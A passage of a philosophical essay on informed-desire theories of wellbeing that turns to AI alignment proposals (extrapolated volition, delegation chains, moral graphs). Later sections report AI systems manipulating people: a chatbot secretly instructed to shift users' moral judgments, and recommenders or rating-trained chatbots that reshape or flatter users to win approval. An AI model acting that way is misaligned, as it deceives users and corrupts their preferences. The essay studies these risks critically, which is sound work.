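Connie Rosati's objections concern the advisor. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper of that year, explains that understanding an option can require emotional capacities the person lacks. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults cannot fully grasp how this hurts them unless she can empathize with them, so her informed self must be empathetic. But if she isn't empathetic herself, she may not care what this kinder person wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

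Rosati also doubts that such an advisor is possible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness, the advisor would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine. He suggests asking what someone would want if she knew everything she herself is capable of knowing, a proposal Rosati might accept.

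Joe Carlsmith gives a more extreme case in *On the limits of idealized values*. He imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, for reasons the real Carlsmith could never understand. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he cannot, or it may have become an alien that started out as him.

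Railton tried to improve the theory by having the informed self choose for the actual one. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, objects that wanting something for a person doesn't make it good for that person. John may want his neighbor to clean their shared path more often only because John would like a cleaner path. If an informed man wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would suspect him of malice. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

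Rosati is not sure how much her objection about authority proves. Shemmer reports that she allows that people can give authority to an informed standpoint if it addresses the concerns that made them seek it. This seems right, and it favors modest idealizations. Ada might well want to know what she would think if she had heard about the telephone call, but she has probably never wondered what she would think if she were vastly more intelligent.

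### The same facts, told differently

Even an advisor who stayed recognizably Ada could reach different conclusions from the same facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that Brandt's vivid reminders could take many forms, which can affect motivation differently. Ada's daughter could describe the son's house with a film of a family dinner or a recording of the noise at six in the morning. Both are accurate, and either would satisfy the instruction to be vivid. She could use both, but would still have to choose how long to spend on each. Velleman adds that nobody can know everything, so we would have to alter a person's mind to make it possible. We could do this in many ways, and the resulting minds might want different things.

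Don Loeb argued in 1995 that the way people acquire information matters too. Hearing something repeatedly can make a person bored or bitter, and what she has already learned can affect how she responds to what she learns next. This problem differs from Sobel's because it can arise even if the person only reads about the lives. Carlsmith mentions a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Someone who reads it early may interpret everything she learns afterwards as an egoist would, but the same person may be unimpressed if she reads it after years of caring for others.

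### Five informed Adas

Suppose Ada's daughter is considering three arrangements: Ada moves to her son's house, stays at home with regular calls from her friend, or stays at home while the carer turns the calls away. Five versions of Ada know the relevant facts, are calm and reason without error. They differ only in ways that the theories discussed so far don't specify.

| How this version became informed | Best | Middle | Worst |
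|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tried the son's house first | Son's house | Home with calls | Home without calls |
| 2. Tried home first | Home with calls | Home without calls | Son's house |
| 3. Saw films of family dinners | Son's house | Home with calls | Home without calls |
| 4. Began as Ada was at sixty | Home with calls | Son's house | Home without calls |
| 5. Gained enough empathy to feel her son's tiredness | Home with calls | Home without calls | Son's house |

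All five prefer home with calls over home without them, but they disagree about the son's house. Three prefer home with calls over the son's house, and two prefer the son's house. They also split three to two between the son's house and home without calls.

The fourth version comes from another of Sobel's objections, that a person has a different informed self for each stage of her life and the theory doesn't determine which one to consult. One could rule out the fifth version because her concern for her son is not about her own good. But she might instead find it unpleasant to live with someone she can see is exhausted.

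### Do informed people agree more?

Perhaps the five would agree if they learned still more. Nobody can test this on Ada, but political scientists have studied what happens when groups become better informed. In a *deliberative poll*, researchers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

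Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, describe the hope that deliberation moves people toward their "full-consideration" attitudes, the attitudes they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. These attitudes are very close to idealized judgments. The study examined each small group's attitudes on each issue in 21 deliberative polls, for a total of 2,601 cases. Groups showed only faint tendencies toward uniformity and moderation, and they did not routinely move toward the nearer extreme.

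Other results suggest that agreement depends on the issue and on what we count as agreement. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major issues. The voters' policy views became much less polarized than those of a control group. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), however, List, Luskin and colleagues found that deliberation did not generally increase agreement about which option was best. It did bring people closer to seeing the options as lying along one line, with each person liking an option less the further it was from her favorite.

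The five Adas already agree in this second sense. If we line up the arrangements from most company to least (son's house, home with calls, home without), every ranking in the table fits the line. They all see the choice as one about company, but they want different amounts of it.

More information seems to change minds. In a review of research on deliberation, Lindell notes studies in which people who knew less changed their opinions more. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, and finds that opinions can reorganize in complex ways that standard measures of polarization may miss. For example, many members of a group could change sides while the group's average stayed the same.

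These results are only indirect evidence about idealized selves, because the participants were different people with different interests and had a few days rather than unlimited time. Social pressure may also have caused some of the agreement they reached, which is why Luskin and colleagues treat growing uniformity as a possible distortion. Still, the results give little reason to assume that information alone would make the five Adas agree.

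### What to do with several answers

A theorist could count only the comparisons that all admissible versions share. The carer's practice of turning away calls then makes Ada worse off. Carlsmith similarly expects that hardly any of his idealized selves would want him to eat as many bricks as possible, however much they disagree about other things. But Ada's daughter can't learn from this theory whether her mother should move. The theory also lets any one version veto a comparison. If we admitted a sixth Ada who had heard all her friend's stories in advance and could no longer bear them, the only comparison the other five share would no longer count.

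The answer also depends on how the versions are weighted. If each has one vote, home with calls beats the son's house by three to two. If versions 1 and 3 count double, the son's house wins by four to three. The weights need a justification, which the facts about Ada may not provide. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when people don't accept it as a final solution for comparing wellbeing between people. The same question applies to procedures in which the versions vote or bargain.

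One could instead avoid the disagreement by privileging a single procedure. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose it. The facts alone don't seem to determine whether Ada should decide when she is calm or when she is passionate. Her actual attitudes might, but she may be torn about how to decide, and we would have to treat her views about procedures as beyond correction. To use her idealized attitudes, we would first have to say how to idealize her. We could require that a procedure produce someone who endorses it, but effective brainwashing would also meet that requirement.

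The remaining response is to accept that some facts about welfare are indeterminate. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compares this with baldness. A good definition of "bald" should leave some cases undecided, and if informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives is better for her, perhaps neither is. This fits well with counting only the comparisons on which the informed versions agree, because it explains why the other comparisons have no answer. A rating can still be clearly wrong. If the informed Adas score Tuesday afternoon anywhere from 4 to 7, there may be no exact value of $V$, but the daughter's 9 is still between 2 and 5 points too high.

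Indeterminacy is a bigger problem when somebody has to act. If some versions of Ada think the move improves her life and others think it makes it worse, there may be no fact about whether her son harms her by insisting on it. He could also consult whichever version agreed with him. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. He knows this in advance, so more information about his preferences would not help him. He still has to accept or decline a marriage proposal, even if it is indeterminate which would be better for him.

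### When there is nobody left to ask

Carlsmith argues that people cannot always settle what to do by deferring to an idealized self. Suppose Ada should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and she now is fully informed. Whether she should move then depends on whether she would move. But she would do what she should, so she has to ask again whether she should move. At some point she has to decide without trying to match anyone else's decision, and her decision may help determine what sort of person she becomes.

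Carlsmith thinks this is true even if all the idealized versions agree. A friend worried that his own ideal self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject the villain's values, because what he would want under certain conditions is only another fact he has to respond to.

The circle is a problem for only some theories. As Carlsmith acknowledges, desires can arise without anyone deciding to have them. An informed Ada might find that she wants to stay at home, and then she needn't consult anybody. The problem is more serious for theories based on judgment, like Dorsey's, but even there she can make up her mind without a further standard to guide her.

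Paul Christiano's comment on the essay is probably the best reply for someone who wants to keep idealization. He agrees that "good" cannot be *defined* as what an idealized self would judge good, but thinks idealization is still a useful guide. People can idealize in "baby steps", correcting the most obvious faults first and letting the improved self decide how to continue. He concedes that even these steps involve value judgments, and that hard questions remain after the urgent faults are corrected.

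Ada's daughter could tell Ada about the missed call, wait for the upset to pass, arrange a week at her son's house, and then ask what else Ada wanted to know before deciding. This process doesn't require Ada to know everything, and she can refuse the next step at each stage. It gives up the claim that some final version of her determines what is good for her, but it keeps most of what made informed judgment attractive. It doesn't eliminate order effects, though, because a week of noisy breakfasts might make Ada fonder of her window than she was before she left.

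## Procedures that approximate ideal judgment

Ada's daughter can tell her mother about the call and arrange a trial week at her son's house. But somebody eventually has to decide about the move, and nobody can ask the fully informed Ada. A hypothetical judgment can still guide a decision if some procedure leads toward it and people can carry out each step, or at least predict how it would go. Doctors do this on a small scale when they ask an unconscious patient's family what she would have chosen. AI researchers have proposed much longer procedures, partly because they don't want to give a very powerful system a fixed list of moral principles that later turns out to be wrong.

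### What would humanity want?

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed such a procedure as the starting goal for a superintelligent AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is for box B, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. To *extrapolate* a person's volition is to work out what he would want if he

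- knew more;
- thought faster and better;
- were more the person he wishes he were;
- had grown up further in the company of other people.

The third change goes beyond Brandt's vivid reminders and Railton's complete information. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. He actually hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count killing Steve as Fred's volition.

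Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can go badly. *Spread* is unpredictability. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only until he gets one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. The distance is short in Fred's case because he would accept box B at once. At long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should stay at short distance, because they extrapolate badly and like to interfere. If Fred has heard their argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks they should accept his decision.

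The AI would extrapolate what everyone would want and act where the results cohere. A majority is not enough for this, since a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can grasp, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

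When extrapolations diverge because humanity has not yet made some decision, the AI leaves the options open and waits. If the extrapolations are too chaotic overall, it calls a programmer or shuts down, so that the attempt fails visibly and does no harm. Waiting is a sensible response to the five informed Adas who disagreed about the son's house, as long as the decision can wait, but if the son has to rent out the spare room by Friday, waiting means that Ada stays at home.

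Yudkowsky considers extrapolating each person separately but rejects it as a starting point because programmers would have to set the rules for how individuals affect one another, and nobody could correct those rules later. He also worries that infants and people with Alzheimer's disease, extrapolated alone, might not want what the rest of us would call rescue. That worry could apply to Ada, but once other people's wishes help determine what the AI does for her, the result is a standard for joint action, not a measure of her welfare.

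It is also unclear how anyone would run the procedure. Yudkowsky calls the central step "something complicated", and within two days of writing the essay he no longer wanted to build in his rules about coherence from the start. He thought the first version mainly needed to determine what humanity would prefer to replace it with. He considers adding a *Last Judge* as a safeguard, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. But a judge's horror would be weak evidence that the outcome was bad, since, as he points out, most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

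### Letting tomorrow's self decide

The delegation procedure that Christiano and colleagues sketch is easier to follow, because nobody in it has to judge more than the near future. Suppose Ada has an AI that is choosing among several actions on her behalf. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The AI considers the futures that might follow each action. Most of them contain a version of Ada tomorrow.
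2. Ada questions the AI about what happens to each of these women over the next day. One may have missed a meal, for instance, while another ate and slept well.
3. She picks the one she would most trust to take over the decision. Call her $H_1$.
4. The AI predicts whom $H_1$ would pick after asking similar questions. That person is $H_2$.
5. The AI continues in this way for a long time, until it reaches a last delegate, $H_{\text{limit}}$.
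6. It takes the action that it predicts $H_{\text{limit}}$ would like best.

In a fuller version, the delegates would also say how much they liked what was happening in each future. Each would choose a probability distribution over successors, because nobody can be sure who will exist tomorrow.

Ada asks the AI whether tomorrow's Ada has eaten, whether anyone has hurt her and whether she really is Ada. These questions have clear answers, and the AI must answer them from its own information, not from what Ada would conclude after watching a convincing video. Ada never has to ask it whether an action's consequences are good, because she judges that herself when she chooses whom to trust. She leaves harder questions, such as whether living with her son suits her, to a delegate who has had time to think about them.

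Some questions about what a thing is seem clear only if we trace its history back far enough. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that must put a strawberry on a plate. If it assembles one from atoms, people may disagree about whether the result is a strawberry. It is much clearer whether somebody picked the fruit from a plant that grew from another strawberry's seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Christiano and colleagues hope to check human reflection in a similar way. A later Ada would then count as a genuine successor because she came from today's Ada by ordinary living and thinking.

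Christiano and colleagues agree that nobody can predict in detail what a person will think after a thousand delegations, but they think the AI can do step 4 without the detail. It needs to keep people safe and acquire resources they can use later, then let them work out what they want. Almost any last delegate would prefer that to being dead or powerless. This is a good answer for large decisions with plenty of time, but it gives less guidance on small, immediate ones, such as whether Ada would rather take the call or watch the roadworks on Tuesday afternoon.

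Ada also differs from the people they mainly have in mind, because her memory is poor and may get worse. She might later be less able to judge than she is today. The procedure lets a person delegate to someone she thinks will decide more wisely, so Ada could name her daughter, who might then make excellent decisions. But if Ada's own response helps constitute her welfare, her daughter's verdict could only be evidence about it, however many careful steps led to choosing her daughter.

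*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version of letting the last self evaluate. If $\tau$ is the whole course of events and $\theta_T$ is what the person prefers at time $T$, the score is

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how far she still supports what happened. The score depends on when we ask. Ada might regret the move after a week and be glad of it after a year, and the formula doesn't determine which $T$ to use. It also doesn't tell us how to find out what $D_{\text{refl}}$ is.

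### Small errors and thin air

A chain of delegation ends well only if each delegate chooses well. Suppose each step has a 0.99 chance of preserving what matters, the steps are independent, and nobody recovers what an earlier delegate has lost. The chance that what matters survives $n$ steps is $0.99^n$, or about 0.37 after 100 steps. The table shows how quickly this chance changes with the reliability of each step. The last column corresponds to a year of daily delegation.

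| Chance of preserving what matters at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 365 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could make the process go badly wrong, but they argue that ordinary life carries the same risk. People already make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on the same "bucket brigade". Christiano and colleagues add that people can be as cautious with an AI's help as without it.

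The reply is fair as a comparison, but it gives us no reason to think that either chain ends well, and Christiano and colleagues say that this is not at all clear. A predicted chain also adds the AI's mistakes about Ada to Ada's own. However, the figure of 0.37 is too low if later delegates can repair damage. If each step also had a 0.05 chance of recovering what was lost, the chance of having it after 100 steps would be about 0.83. Repair is plausible when Ada has forgotten a fact, because someone can remind her, but less plausible when she has stopped caring about something, because she then has no reason to want to care about it again.

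A change of mind is not necessarily an error. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates changes in moral judgment that come from further reflection from those that come from fatigue or wandering attention, and argues that an AI should follow only the first kind. If Ada's judgment changes tomorrow, the AI would have to know which kind of change had occurred.

Surroundings can also corrupt every delegate in the same way. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people can think properly only in air of a certain composition and pressure. People who breathe slightly different air for a long time go mad, but so slowly that an onlooker would notice nothing wrong.

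This is a problem for one of their own safeguards. To protect people from subtle manipulation, they suggest distrusting a conclusion that somebody reaches in only one of many futures that looked equally good to her beforehand. Suppose the AI considers many possible atmospheres, and Ada eventually goes mad in all but the few that resemble ordinary air. If the AI goes by the majority, it will treat madness as the proper result of reflection and distrust the conclusions she reaches while sane.

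We cannot find the normal conditions for judgment by counting possible conditions. The same is true of color. Daylight is only one of countless possible kinds of light, and a tomato would look brown or gray in many of the others. Christiano and colleagues would let the AI override the majority when one situation is closest to the environment people have lived in and adapted to. They don't want it to favor whatever would happen by default, because the default might include someone else's clever manipulation.

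Their rule handles the air well, but familiar conditions can be bad. If a care home had taught Ada to want very little, it would still be the environment she was used to, so we would need some other reason to discount the views she formed there.

### Five hundred Americans and a moral graph

Nobody has run either of these procedures, but *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial of a much more modest one with 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three deliberately divisive requests to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion wanted advice, a parent wanted a ten-year-old to do his homework, and somebody asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

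In *Moral Graph Elicitation*, a chatbot built on GPT-4 first interviewed each participant about what the answer should take into account. The researchers wanted *values*, meaning the things a person attends to in a choice because they matter in themselves. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you care whether it is open, but only as a means. You also care whether it is quiet enough for a real conversation, which is closer to a value. When participants began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves. Nearly all participants (97%) arrived at a *values card* that listed what they paid attention to.

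GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what had been important about the old one, or balanced it against something else. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop.

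They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, so a value gained more from beating a highly ranked value than from beating a low-ranked one. On the abortion question, women who had considered an abortion expressed the value "informed autonomy" most often. As votes came in, that value rose under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This suggests that the method can pick out relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance, though this is a single example.

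Following the arrows is a little like following Ada's delegates, since each voter judges one small improvement and nobody has to recognize the wisest value from many steps away. But different people vote on different arrows, and nobody goes through the whole sequence. Klingefjord and colleagues assume that if A improves on B and D improves on A, then D improves on B, but their evidence for this covers only one further step.

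Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman compare their moral graph with Yudkowsky's proposal, which they think treats people as black boxes and leaves it unclear how an AI should work out what those people would want. Anyone can inspect a moral graph and trace a value to the people who expressed it, but the graph contains only as much wisdom as some participant already had. They hope a superintelligent AI could one day suggest new arrows, each marking one value as wiser than another, for people to check.

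Edelman and Klingefjord later joined a larger group to write *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025), which calls for "thick" models of value that represent why people care about something as well as what they choose. They object that theories of corrected preferences cannot explain what counts as "full information" without borrowing a view of human flourishing from elsewhere. They also acknowledge that their alternative is still mostly theoretical.

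AI companies have used simpler surveys. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes asking more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave. Their views largely matched OpenAI's written rules, and OpenAI changed some rules where they differed. In a follow-up, participants rated criteria for good answers on a scale from strongly avoiding something to strongly wanting it. They could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated these, so a participant with an unusual insight could not persuade the others. The moral graph, by contrast, was designed to let such insights spread.

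Other researchers have tried to help people reason together. According to *Habermolt* (2026), people in a large British study preferred statements of a group's common ground written by the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from 2024, to those written by human mediators. Participants had to keep reading and replying, so *Habermolt* proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves effort but brings back the problem of step 4, because the representative has to predict what the person it represents would say.

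*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens repeatedly draft and revise the document that sets a model's values, and mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. These labels would allow for the possibility that informed people never converge. In tests with simulated citizens, the process held up when half of them were bad actors, provided that 75% of the deliberative body meant well. We don't yet know how real citizens would behave.

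### What approval of a procedure shows

In the 2024 study, 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. They also rated the process higher than separate, similarly representative groups rated a rival method in which people vote on short written statements. These results are encouraging about whether people would accept such a process, particularly on a subject like abortion. Acceptance may even help make the process a fair way to settle a disagreement, at least among the people who took part.

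They are much weaker evidence that the values at the top are the wisest ones. Each participant saw only three of the 85 values, their own and two neighbors, when judging whether the placement was fair. Nobody had yet trained a model on the graph, so participants could not judge what it would lead a chatbot to tell the girl. GPT-4 had also written the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One could test this by writing equally convincing stories in which the same people change in the opposite direction and checking whether participants approve of those too.

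A later experiment suggests that people may not notice when a conversation influences their moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and others with a neutral one. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing.

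The sample was small, and the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ones up, but extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. If they are right, a participant's good opinion of an interview is little evidence of whether it clarified her values or changed them.

Approval matters more when it is part of what we want to know. If Ada's children ask whether the family accepts using a trial week to decide about the move, then everyone saying yes gives them most of the answer. If they ask whether Ada is better off at her son's house, they also have to look at how she is doing there.

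## When the person judging can be changed

Suppose the care agency stops asking Ada's daughter for ratings and asks Ada herself, every afternoon, how satisfied she is. A carer can raise this number by giving Ada better afternoons, or by getting her to expect worse ones. If her satisfaction depends on how an afternoon compares with what she has come to expect, we can write it very roughly as

$$\text{satisfaction} = 5 + q - e$$

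where $q$ is how much the afternoon offers her, on a scale from 0 to 10, and $e$ is how much she expects on the same scale. One carer spends six extra hours a week arranging telephone calls and outings. Another cancels the daily walk, and remarks now and then that friends drift away at Ada's age and that outings are more trouble than they are worth.

| | What the afternoon offers ($q$) | What Ada expects ($e$) | Satisfaction |
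|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| After the first carer's calls and outings | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| After the second carer's remarks | 4 | 2 | 7 |

Ada reports her feelings honestly and accurately in both cases. A thief who hacks the vault camera changes what people believe about the diamond, but the diamond is still gone. The second carer, however, has changed Ada's satisfaction itself. A direct translator with complete access to her mind would correctly report a 7 for either carer, so an honest AI would not protect her here. If Ada's welfare consists in her satisfaction, both carers have raised her welfare equally.

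Even if nobody intends this, the agency will tend to keep the second kind of carer if it keeps those who get the highest ratings for each hour of wages. The first carer is also at a disadvantage because Ada may get used to the calls. Once she expects an 8, her satisfaction falls back to 5, although her afternoons are still as good as they were. The second carer can keep Ada's expectations down with another remark.

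Theories of wellbeing disagree about whether the second carer has helped or harmed Ada. An objective list theorist will say that Ada has lost company and exercise and gained nothing that makes up for them. A hedonist will say that the remarks did her some good if she really enjoys her afternoons more now. Sumner would not count her new satisfaction towards her wellbeing, however well informed it is, because it comes from learning to expect little.

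### Wanting only what one can get

The philosopher Jon Elster made the phrase *adaptive preferences* familiar with his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour and that he doesn't want them. If we count only what the fox wants, he loses nothing by going without. Elster thought this was a serious problem for theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants.

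Elster objected to only some cases of wanting less. A Stoic may decide, after some thought, to stop caring about wealth, whereas the fox's preference changes without his noticing why. Elster also suggested a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. Someone who has always lived in the country may prefer it, but come to prefer the city after moving there. If he prefers the country again as soon as he has to move back, his preference was probably just following his circumstances, but if he goes on missing the city, he probably learned something there.

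Amartya Sen made a similar argument about poverty. People who have long been deprived may learn to take pleasure in small comforts and stop wanting what seems out of reach, so a measure based on pleasure or desire can understate their deprivation. He cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which nearly half of the widowers but only 2.5% of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent, though widows there were especially deprived.

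In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government program encouraged them to see their situation as unjust, and then they began to make demands. A satisfaction survey might have recorded a fall in their satisfaction just as their prospects were improving.

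One objection is that this reasoning lets outsiders dismiss anyone whose contentment they find hard to believe. Elizabeth Barnes raises it about disability. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and other people often explain this away as adaptation. But that explanation already assumes that disability is bad for people, which is what the testimony was evidence against. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that a preference can be worth satisfying even if it arose by adaptation, as long as the person would endorse it on reflection. This seems right in many ordinary cases. Ada, for example, would probably be miserable if she still wanted to run a shop.

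An outsider can deny that Ada's satisfaction proves her afternoons are good enough without making her spend them differently, and this reduces the paternalism. Nussbaum thinks governments should secure people's opportunities, which she calls capabilities, and mostly leave adults to decide whether to use them. The agency could do this by making sure Ada can easily have calls and outings, then letting her decline them. Part of the objection remains, because somebody still has to choose which opportunities matter.

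It has less force against the complaint about the second carer. We don't need a theory of how old people should live to distrust a preference that someone else produced to save herself work. But this reason for distrust depends on the preference's history, which a rating form doesn't record.

### Which Bob should the AI satisfy?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system takes an action $a_t$ that moves the world from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change both the world and the person:

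$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad \text{reward} = R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The reward is now indexed by $\theta$, and someone has to decide which $\theta$ to use. In Ada's case, $\theta$ includes what she expects of an afternoon, and the second carer's remarks are actions that change it.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently rates each showing at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he would rate each at +100 and would want the AI to keep showing them even if he later lost interest. Suppose that leaving him alone is worth 0 and the AI acts three times.

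| Whose evaluation counts | Always show | Never show | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 | Never show |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Always show |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 | Always show |

An AI that tries to satisfy the *current* Bob at each step, since he is the one who lives through it, accepts his displeasure at the first step to gain his approval at the next two. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time do something similar, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

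Relying on the *final* Bob also has some appeal, because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But it gives the AI even more freedom, because the original Bob's objections no longer count. According to Carroll and colleagues, training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers comes close to this standard. If a flattering or one-sided answer wins the reader over, she will reward it with a high rating.

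The *initial* Bob gives the right answer in the table only because he started out sensible. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one, and would convert him back if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again every year might not end the lock-in, because he would repeat the preference the AI had maintained.

This standard also doesn't always keep people as they are. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves the initial Derek will encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as he lives, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is living that life.

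Influence can also lower ratings at first and raise them later. Suppose the second carer's remarks make Ada gloomy for eight weeks, with a satisfaction of 2 instead of 4, before she settles at 7. The carer's total falls 16 points behind over those eight weeks and then gains 3 a week, so it is 10 points behind at a ten-week review but moves ahead in week 14. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after entering the second. If her long-run average rating would be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, a system that maximizes her current ratings will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

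Planning only one step ahead is safer in some cases but not in others. A system that plans this way would leave Bob alone, because his first reaction is −100. But a recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait every time, even though the user gradually loses trust in its recommendations. With a longer horizon, the recommender could account for that loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, some of which rely on how the person would have changed without the AI. One version scores each action by the preferences she would have had by then, and a stricter version forbids the AI to alter the course of her preferences at all. Either would protect Ada from the second carer's remarks. But under either, the AI would not aim to improve how her preferences develop, which is what people want from a teacher or a therapist. It is also hard to say what "without"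 means for a carer, because Ada would soon be in a terrible state if nobody looked after her.

Another standard is to treat one state of mind as correct and act on the judgments a person would make in it, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. This works if that state of mind is the right one, but choosing it presupposes an answer to the question the other standards were meant to settle.

The last standard consults every self the person could become. If $\pi$ is the AI's policy and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, Carroll and colleagues call $\pi$ *unambiguously desirable* when

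$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the total reward that a person in state $\theta$ would expect. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it cannot improve for any self without making things worse for another. The first carer's calls probably pass this test, since Ada would welcome them whether she expected a 2 or a 6. The second carer's remarks fail because the present Ada would object. But "every reachable $\theta$" includes the selves that only manipulation could produce. If somebody could persuade Ada that her friend was a thief, that possible Ada would veto the calls, even though nobody has said a word against the friend. With Bob, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

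Each of the eight standards either allows manipulation or is too cautious. A purely mathematical remedy probably doesn't exist, because our judgment of Bob's case can change while every number in it stays the same. Suppose instead that he dreads physiotherapy and rates the first session at −100, but after it he is glad of every session and would want to continue even if his enthusiasm faded. Most people would then want the AI to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled these questions.

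### Three defenses

The simplest defense is to rigidify, which here means scoring every future afternoon by the responses Ada has now. If we hold her expectations at 6, the first carer still gets a 7, but the second gets 5 + 4 − 6 = 3. The second carer can't raise this score with remarks about fickle friends, because any later change in Ada's expectations doesn't count.

The drawback is that Ada cannot outgrow the standard either. Suppose she would give an afternoon at the choir a 3 today, but an 8 after a month of going. Under the rigidified standard, every choir afternoon counts as a 3 for the rest of her life. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot trained on what its user, Charlie, approves of at the beginning. If he starts out attached to unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may keep encouraging them after he would have begun to question them.

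A defender could reply that the present Ada may want to change. If she would like to be someone who enjoys music, her present preferences already count in favor of the choir. This is a fair reply, and it means rigidifying blocks only growth that a person doesn't value in advance. But that includes many of the changes people are later most grateful for, which they didn't value beforehand because they couldn't have imagined them.

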